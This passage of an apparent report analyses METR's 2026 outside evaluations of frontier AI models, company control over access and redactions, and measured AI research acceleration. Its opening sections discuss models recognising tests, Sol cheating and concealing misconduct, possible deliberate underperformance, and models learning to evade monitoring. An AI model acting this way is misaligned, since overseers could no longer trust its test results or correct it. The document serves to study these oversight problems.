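METR had another reason for caution because it saw "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. Lawrence Chan, who had left METR by July, told Axios that models were increasingly learning to recognise evaluations. When a model knows it is being tested, testers have to work out how it would behave otherwise. In these sources, neither METR nor Chan says how often Sol recognised a test or how much this changed its behaviour.

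Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from a good result. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would hide its mistakes from users. The evaluator has a test that exposes four out of five such models and never fails an honest one. If the model passes, the chance that it would hide its mistakes falls to about 5%.

Now suppose a dishonest model has a 75% chance of recognising the test, and always behaves well if it does. The test then exposes only one dishonest model in five, and a pass lowers the chance that the model is dishonest from 20% to about 17%. The evaluator learns very little from the pass, although the model's record is as clean as before.

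Repeating a test helps only if the model sometimes fails to recognise that it is being tested. If a fixed feature of the test reveals this, the model will recognise the test every time, and a hundred runs without bad behaviour will be little more informative than one. Bad behaviour is still informative, but a model that believes nothing in the test is real may also break rules it would follow elsewhere.

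Low scores lose value in the same way, because a model may underperform on purpose, perhaps because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. High scores earned without cheating keep their value, so evaluation awareness does the most damage to estimates of the upper limit of a model's capabilities.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol had cheated and concealed misconduct fairly openly, and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught relevant incidents, which the company shared with METR. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also notice more serious tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. It partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions.

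This is only modest reassurance, because monitoring that catches careless misconduct may miss misconduct that a model takes care to hide. METR said that it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, ordinary testing before release cannot determine whether a model behaves better or just hides its behaviour better, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

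Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the audit covered thousands of simulated scenarios and acknowledges that its alignment testing still has limits. A model would score well on the audit if it behaved better or if it had become better at recognising simulations. METR's evaluation could not help distinguish between these explanations because it did not look at alignment.

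### Staying on good terms

Chan attributed the short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks to the fact that companies let outsiders test their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", as Chan told Axios. A tester who depends on a company's goodwill might choose gentler questions or soften a conclusion without writing anything false, and readers couldn't tell.

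METR's record shows how much outside testing depends on companies' consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since 2023 and marks 12 as partnerships with developers, including every report on an American company's model. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models.

METR does not seem to have lost access because of its criticism so far. In May it published a review finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported a major conclusion about risk, and it tested new Anthropic models in June and September. Companies also benefit from working with respected testers, as Anthropic did when it mentioned METR in the Opus 5.5 launch announcement. A smaller, less well-known organisation is probably more likely to lose access if it criticises a company.

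METR has tried to remove money from its relationship with AI developers. Most of its funding comes from donors, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office.

METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. In late 2025, METR said it could make excellent use of around $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work. Money is therefore unlikely to be its main constraint now. If companies stopped giving METR free use of their public models, it could pay for a good deal of testing, but it can't buy access to a model that a company refuses to share.

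The contracts also give companies power over what testers publish. OpenAI had a legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about Sol's risks that depended on confidential information. METR said they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

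Government institutes also depend on consent for access. The reported threat to the British institute's access in September 2026 came from a request by the Trump administration, so a larger staff or better tests would not have prevented it.

Some government work needs no such permission. The institute has tested how reliably different monitors detect problems, using METR's published dataset of examples of model behaviour that undermines tests. This can improve an evaluator's methods, but it provides no information about a model the institute has never seen.

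Evaluators have tried to agree on better terms. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, to which METR staff contributed. METR's own evaluations do well on transparency, since the Sol and Opus 5.5 reports both open with a note on what the company could change, but less well on independence, because the companies kept some power over the text. A voluntary standard cannot make a company agree to its terms, but it can help testers to ask for the same ones, which makes it harder for a company to favour the least demanding tester.

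### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on individual employees at the company it is evaluating to answer its questions and explain what it is looking at. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang helped to lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

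The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers. OpenAI said at the time that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

The three replied on October 8 with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They denied leaking information for a September article about OpenAI's Astra model, and said the company had never raised with them a rumoured allegation about a board-level memo.

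Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The letter argues that close contact was essential to building trust, and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation. According to the letter, Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood.

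Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. Korbak and colleagues say she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced models could still be monitored. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed and understood that senior people supported the work. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

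OpenAI responded on October 9 that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, which it did not disclose. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

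These accounts conflict less over METR than they appear to, because OpenAI never publicly denied that Korbak's communication with METR was a reason, and only Korbak reported being told that it was. He may have given METR something the rules clearly prohibited, or he may have done what the investigation required under rules that were still changing. The two sides disagree most directly about whether the policies were clear, and nobody has published the documents that would settle it.

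The dismissals could reduce what evaluators learn, even if OpenAI was right to make them. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied on an interview with an Anthropic employee, and its assessment of Sol drew on incidents that OpenAI chose to share. Employees who don't know what they may say will probably say less, and outside testers may never learn what was omitted. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to clarify how its staff may work with outside safety organisations.

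They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI had not ended the work by November 16, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and Apollo Research among four organisations that would work inside the company. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

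### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that outside testing should begin during training rather than just before release, because a capable model with bad aims could cause harm during training or while its developer is testing it. The Hugging Face breach supports this, since it happened before anyone had finished testing the models involved. METR had similarly argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment was not an adequate way to manage AI risk.

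Earlier testing would take time that companies are reluctant to give. METR's usual measurement takes one to two weeks, so pausing a three-month training run for it once a month would add three to six weeks. The company could keep training while the testers worked, but their results would then describe an older version of the model.

The delay could grow as models take on longer tasks. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said at a machine-learning conference that models would soon be able to work for weeks or indefinitely. The Information reported that evaluating a model could then take longer than training it, which might slow development. Some people would welcome a slower pace, but a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors.

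Half-trained models are also harder to test well. They may not yet follow instructions reliably, so a low score could reflect unfinished training more than a lack of ability. Testers would have to repeat much of their elicitation work for each version, and a reassuring mid-training result would not cover what the model learned afterwards.

Companies would have to trust outsiders with more of their secrets, including how they train their models, and they have some reason to hesitate. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its public systems, although it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Testing can also be dangerous if the model can escape the test environment. Chan told Axios that earlier tests, stronger isolation and monitoring would all help, but that it is hard to contain something much smarter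 than the people who built the container.

METR prefers to assess a whole company at regular intervals, including the models it uses only internally. METR's *Progress Report* for March to June 2026 calls this much more promising for assessing misalignment risks than examining a single model at release. Regular assessments would interrupt training less than Hobbhahn's proposal, but a company could train a new model and start using it between assessments.

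## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR applied this company-wide approach to Anthropic's research between August 12 and October 29, 2026. It wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI. On November 5, METR concluded that the models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI had probably caused most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

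### Who got in and what they saw

METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

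The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. METR could put these models on a timeline because it knew when each became available to most employees. METR also saw measurements from training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and forecasts for a future model.

Brinsa reports that this was more than METR had expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to take their scores from Anthropic's records. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

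Two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could still require them to redact sensitive findings.

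### What "twice the rate" measures

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results, so models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

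At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. This does not mean its models became twice as capable or its staff got twice as much done. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how far the gains carry over to less clearly defined work.

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on METR's assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, which stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year, METR's main analysis would put the new rate at 19 points, while its alternatives would put it anywhere from 11, which is hardly an acceleration, to 29. METR said that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

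It is also hard to tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump. If scores rise steadily by 19 points over a year, they gain 9.5 in the first six months. If one unusually good model instead adds 9 points at the start and progress continues at the old rate of 10 points a year, scores still rise by 19 over the year, but they gain 14 in the first six months. Models from the middle and end of the period can help separate the two explanations. The newest unreleased models led METR to consider a lasting change more likely.

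When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could exaggerate its later gains, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which is a problem for any version of the index.

METR judged the overall figure to be about two, based on the index and the evidence it could not publish. It would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, though it did not calculate this range as a confidence interval. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

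### How much of the increase came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. On that estimate, if Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

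The 80% figure is a guess, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they tried far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

For now, AI mainly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might do so soon.

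### What Anthropic removed

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table below lists METR's main public conclusions alongside the relevant withheld material.

| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The AECI results and METR's overall estimate | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
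| How much is due to AI? | A rough guess of 80% | METR's main reasons for the guess |
| Will something slow progress down? | METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year | Details of the possible bottlenecks |
| How good will future models be? | No forecasts | Details of the forecasts METR saw |

Readers can check the first of these conclusions best, because the scores of public models and the argument about how to fit a trend to them are open to anyone. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone are consistent with one jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models, which nobody outside Anthropic can retest.

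The second and third conclusions are much harder to check. A reader who doubts the 80% figure cannot see which evidence persuaded METR or how else one might interpret it. Mowshowitz thinks METR implied that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. It may, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

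Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Estimates of algorithmic progress could plausibly do that by showing competitors which lines of research work. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

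Because METR had the right to disclose redactions, readers still know that important evidence is missing, roughly what it concerns, and that METR's conclusions depend on it. Otherwise, they could have mistaken the public benchmark analysis for METR's whole case.

### The terms of the four-company report

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a different arrangement that METR had piloted earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared private information about the models' abilities, how staff used them and the pace of progress. This access was better in one respect than what METR had in the autumn, because METR could test the unreleased models itself.

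METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before publication and made small changes to improve accuracy or add information.

Until a company approved the use of its private information in the public report, it could leave the pilot without METR disclosing that it had taken part. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company started and dropped out. A company that disliked its private report could have left to keep the results out of the public one, so the companies in the public report may look better than the full group METR originally assessed.

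The companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR rarely objected to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It said its need for good working relationships had influenced these choices.

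By November METR could tell readers more about what was missing, though Anthropic had removed far more of the important evidence. Even Anthropic's own terms still varied between reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the company's internal risk report for their October review, because they had agreed to the older terms before Anthropic announced its new policy on evaluators.

### Shorter forecasts

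Ajeya Cotra called the assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra, 2026). Cotra did not work on it or see the unredacted version. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated once it reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided AI plausibly explains the increase. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thought it already had.

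That depends on the baseline. METR measured the increase against the pace of progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that progress may have been unusually slow then. If Anthropic had once sustained a pace 25% faster than in that period, twice the baseline pace would be only 1.6 times its earlier peak.

Cotra also estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit a year and compute still does, algorithms must contribute three units to double the total from two to four. In Cotra's simple economic model, experiments depend equally on labour and computing power, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that speed would take nine times as much labour. Cotra put this step at four to nine times, then raised the estimate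 to about ten because new ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.

The amount of labour required is very sensitive to METR's estimate. With the same equal split, and before allowing for harder ideas, an acceleration of 1.3 times requires about 2.6 times as much labour, while an acceleration of 3 times requires 25 times as much.

Cotra thought the figure of ten matched informal polls surprisingly well. Anthropic staff had voted with emoji reactions on how much faster the best internal model made them, and the average was about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, with good reason, since developers in its 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

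In July, Kwa (2026) had tried to estimate the speed-up from public figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Under that assumption, every economic model Kwa tried showed coding agents alone speeding up researchers by a factor of more than two. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

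AI progress could compound if faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reported that many people had shortened their forecasts after reading METR's report. He had changed his own only slightly because he already expected something similar. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

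Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also considered the central finding significant despite the missing evidence. One argument for shorter forecasts is that METR saw nothing likely to stop further acceleration, but this is among the conclusions hardest for readers to check.

### Objections to unseen evidence

In September, before METR's report came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. The science of how AI systems might escape human control is young, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. Six weeks later, Cotra was relying on METR's judgement about AI's contribution, and Anthropic had redacted the reasons for that judgement.

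Brinsa objects that Anthropic controlled the evidence, although METR controlled its own conclusions. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Investors may welcome rapid progress, so the headline finding did not clearly go against the company's interests. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down.

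Kelsey Piper, a journalist, proposed that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supported the idea. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked the company for the full report on November 27. White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

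Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that Anthropic's reason for keeping the material from competitors does not apply to a committee that would not publish it. The company could still worry about leaks, but a confidential copy would at least let someone other than METR and Anthropic examine the basis for the 80% figure.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

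In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

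The two companies may have been progressing differently, which would fit the lower figure METR got when it included other developers' models. They also used different indexes, and METR found by trying alternatives that the choice of scale alone can turn a near-doubling into almost no acceleration. METR did not do a similar assessment at DeepMind, so there is no outside estimate to compare with the company's own.

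In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI could have become more important in the weeks since October, or it could have kept progress steady as improvements became harder to find. In the second case both statements would be true, because a steady rate does not show how fast progress would have been without AI. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the kind of internal data METR saw at Anthropic.

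### Access by right

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers can now avoid an outside assessment by not inviting an evaluator, but those covered by the law could not avoid an audit this way. The audit requirement alone does not determine how much of the evidence the public would see.

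The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the bill has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Anthropic kept progressing at twice its old rate, it would make as much progress in those 18 months as it used to make in three years.

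The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Enforcing such a limit would take a more precise measure than METR had in November. If the limit were 1.5 times the historical rate, for example, METR's main analysis would put Anthropic over it, but some of the alternative analyses would put the company well under.

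## METR's November 2026 tests of long tasks and judgement

METR replaced its exhausted task suite in the autumn and published results from harder tasks on November 20, 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They also tested models on work that no program can grade, including designing AI evaluations, which is part of METR's own job.

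### Longer tasks with estimated times

The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Some of these tasks would take people far longer than any in the old suite, which had none over 30 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Models can do this and still fail half of the tasks that take people 27 hours, because skilled people fail long tasks too, and METR has traditionally based a task's length only on the people who succeed.

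*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR timed people on some of the new tasks, but that most of the human times are estimates. In the January suite, about 80% of such estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length. If the new estimates are about as accurate and their errors are independent, the errors would mostly cancel, and the average over 25 tasks would usually be within a factor of about 1.3 of the true average.

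Errors that the estimators share don't cancel out, however many tasks METR adds. If they consistently think long tasks take twice as long as they do, the top horizon is really 13.5 hours instead of 27. The doubling time would also be wrong if the estimates were right for two-hour tasks but double the true length for tasks estimated at 27 hours. Going from 2 hours to 27 takes about 3.8 doublings, and one of those would come from the error, so the true doubling time would be about 4.9 months instead of 3.6.

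Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking any suite that METR extends to longer tasks by plotting how hard each task is for AI against how long it takes people. In the January suite, human time predicted difficulty for AI well overall, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty stayed flat. If the new long tasks include another flat stretch, a modest improvement in a model could raise its horizon by many hours.

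Faisal recounts a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is compatible with a 27-hour horizon. With a fairly typical slope for METR's curve (b = 0.6), a model with that horizon has about a 42% chance of completing a 40-hour task, so it can finish a week's work fairly often but not reliably.

### From 12 hours in February to 27 in November

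In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Doubling every 3.6 months would have raised that to about 68 hours by November, but the best models reached only 27 hours.

The February figure was very noisy, but noise alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Projecting the ends of its 95% interval forward in the same way gives a range from 30 to about 370 hours, and 27 hours is just below that range. For the projection to land on 27 hours, Opus 4.6's true horizon would need to have been about 4.8 hours, which is lower than METR's estimate of 5.3 hours for the older and weaker Opus 4.5.

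A few smaller corrections explain the gap more easily. When METR left out the public tasks, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 7.2 hours, which projects to 41 hours in November. If the new tasks are also harder for AI than old ones of the same length, and shorten a model's horizon by about a third, the projection falls to 27 hours. A difference of that size would not be surprising, since changing the tasks in January moved some models' horizons by more than half.

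The doubling time may also be a little short for the whole period. The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and reaching 27 hours 20 months later means doubling every 4.2 months. At that pace, 7.2 hours in February would have become about 32 in November, which is close to the measured figure even if the new tasks are no harder. This is only a rough check because it mixes two suites, but it gives no reason to think that progress slowed sharply during 2026, as comparing only the 12 and the 27 might suggest.

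### Models as designers of evaluations

METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research. Its staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Yet the same summary reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

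These statements probably answer different questions, which would explain why they seem to conflict. A rating just above the bar describes the quality of a design, while usefulness depends on whether METR would spend staff time building and running it. An editor may likewise judge an article barely good enough to publish and still not publish it. Neither statement implies that METR has adopted an evaluation designed by AI. Together they suggest that the best models went from clearly inadequate to nearly adequate in about a year.

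The lack of useful designs deserves more weight the more designs there were and the more often people's proposals would pass. If one in ten proposals by experienced evaluators were useful, and a model were equally good, there would be about a 35% chance that none of its ten designs were useful. With thirty designs, the chance would be 4%. Scoring the models' designs alongside people's proposals, without names attached, would therefore be more informative than scoring the models' designs alone.

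METR's staff are the right people to decide whether METR would use a design, but they are less reliable judges of whether it would work, because many faults appear only when someone runs the test. METR had approved every task in its original suite, yet it removed or revised 40% of them in January. Staff could likewise miss faults in an AI's design, or reject an unfamiliar idea that would have worked.

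Scores collected a year apart are also hard to compare because people's standards change. After a year of watching models beat their tests, evaluators may expect more from a new model, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also have grown used to AI writing and mark it more generously. METR could limit both problems by having the same people score old and new models' designs together, in random order. It could also build a few of the designs that staff rejected to find out how often the rejections were right.

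In the second judgement task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Like philosophy, AI research has questions that experiments can't settle, such as whether an argument that a system is safe has a gap in it.

The quality of an argument has no answer key, so a test like this usually has to compare the scores a model gives to arguments with those given by human experts. A model does badly if it agrees with the experts less than they agree with one another. A bad result is good evidence of a weakness while models are clearly worse than people, but poor evidence once they are about as good, because a model would lose marks for noticing a flaw that all the experts had missed. At that point, the experts would have to read the model's reasons and decide whether those reasons had changed their minds.

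AI already does parts of an evaluator's work. METR has used models to summarise transcripts and estimate how long tasks would take people, and Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. These tasks have fairly definite answers, and a person can check a sample of them. Deciding what to test next is harder to delegate, yet evaluators need the most help with it because models keep becoming too capable for existing tests. The evidence from November suggests that AI can help evaluators build and run tests, but that evaluators still have to come up with good tests themselves.

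Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. Kapoor co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Nguyen and Fithian contrast with *AI 2027*, which describes very fast progress. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

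These results are unsurprising partly because of how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, so the method works best when a program can score attempts quickly. It is much harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

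Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the same conclusion. It found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another measure, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

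### OpenAI's record of its own tasks

Two days before METR's report came out, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which includes figures on how its agents do with real work from its employees. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The table gives this figure and three others from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are rough time horizons, found by drawing METR's curve through the middle of the two task-length bands (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

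| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, but the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents got much better at longer tasks but still failed a fair number of short ones, so the curve became flatter. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they lie well below the two bands.

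Ramez Naam's critique, which appeared the day after METR's report, focuses on the 80% horizon. Faisal reports that Naam put it at about nine minutes inside Google and an adjusted 16 minutes inside OpenAI. METR had not measured all the models involved, so Naam estimated their horizons on METR's scale from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This method produced the ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. For the best models on September 1, it gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

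The two largest ratios, 133 and 177, are probably too high. METR's November result of 27 hours was at 50% success, not 80%. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, the best public models have an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours on METR's new tasks. That is still 17 to 25 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 30 to 45 times Google's nine minutes.

Much of the remaining difference may come from whose time each organisation counts. METR times people who are new to a task, and on METR's own code they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the company's code, a task that takes them 2.2 hours might take an outsider 11 to 40 hours, a range that includes METR's 27 hours. At 80% success, the same adjustment turns OpenAI's 16 minutes into 80 minutes to five hours, which only just reaches METR's range.

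The two measures also count success differently. METR gives a model a complete description of the task and everything it needs. An employee may leave out something that a colleague would know or ask about, and an agent that needs even one correction doesn't count as finishing without help. Naam discusses the objection that some of the employees' tasks may be impossible as set. If 15% of them were, agents would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Excluding the impossible tasks would roughly double OpenAI's implied 80% horizon, to a little over half an hour.

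A shortage of computing power is probably not holding the agents back, at least for the heaviest users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers' agents cost as much as $23,000 a day.

Success rates depend heavily on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users. A company that gave its agents equal numbers of each would record 52% success. If it moved to 60% monitoring, it would record 57% without any improvement in the agents. Employees will tend to shift the mix this way as they learn what agents are good at, and they may also give agents harder work as the agents improve. The rise from 23% to 46% is too large for a small shift in the mix to explain, but it doesn't measure ability alone.

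Naam has good grounds to object to forecasts that treat a METR horizon as the length of job an AI company can give its agents. A company planning its research cares about how much staff time it can save and how often someone will have to step in. OpenAI's figures are better evidence on both points than any extrapolation of METR's chart. But they are weaker evidence that METR's trend is wrong, because they cover different tasks and measure human time differently.

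Naam's comparison also uses little or no data from Anthropic, the developer whose progress had caused the most alarm that month, because the company had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam called on Anthropic to publish equally detailed figures. Anthropic had also redacted the strongest evidence in METR's assessment of the company's research.

### Whether capability has a speed

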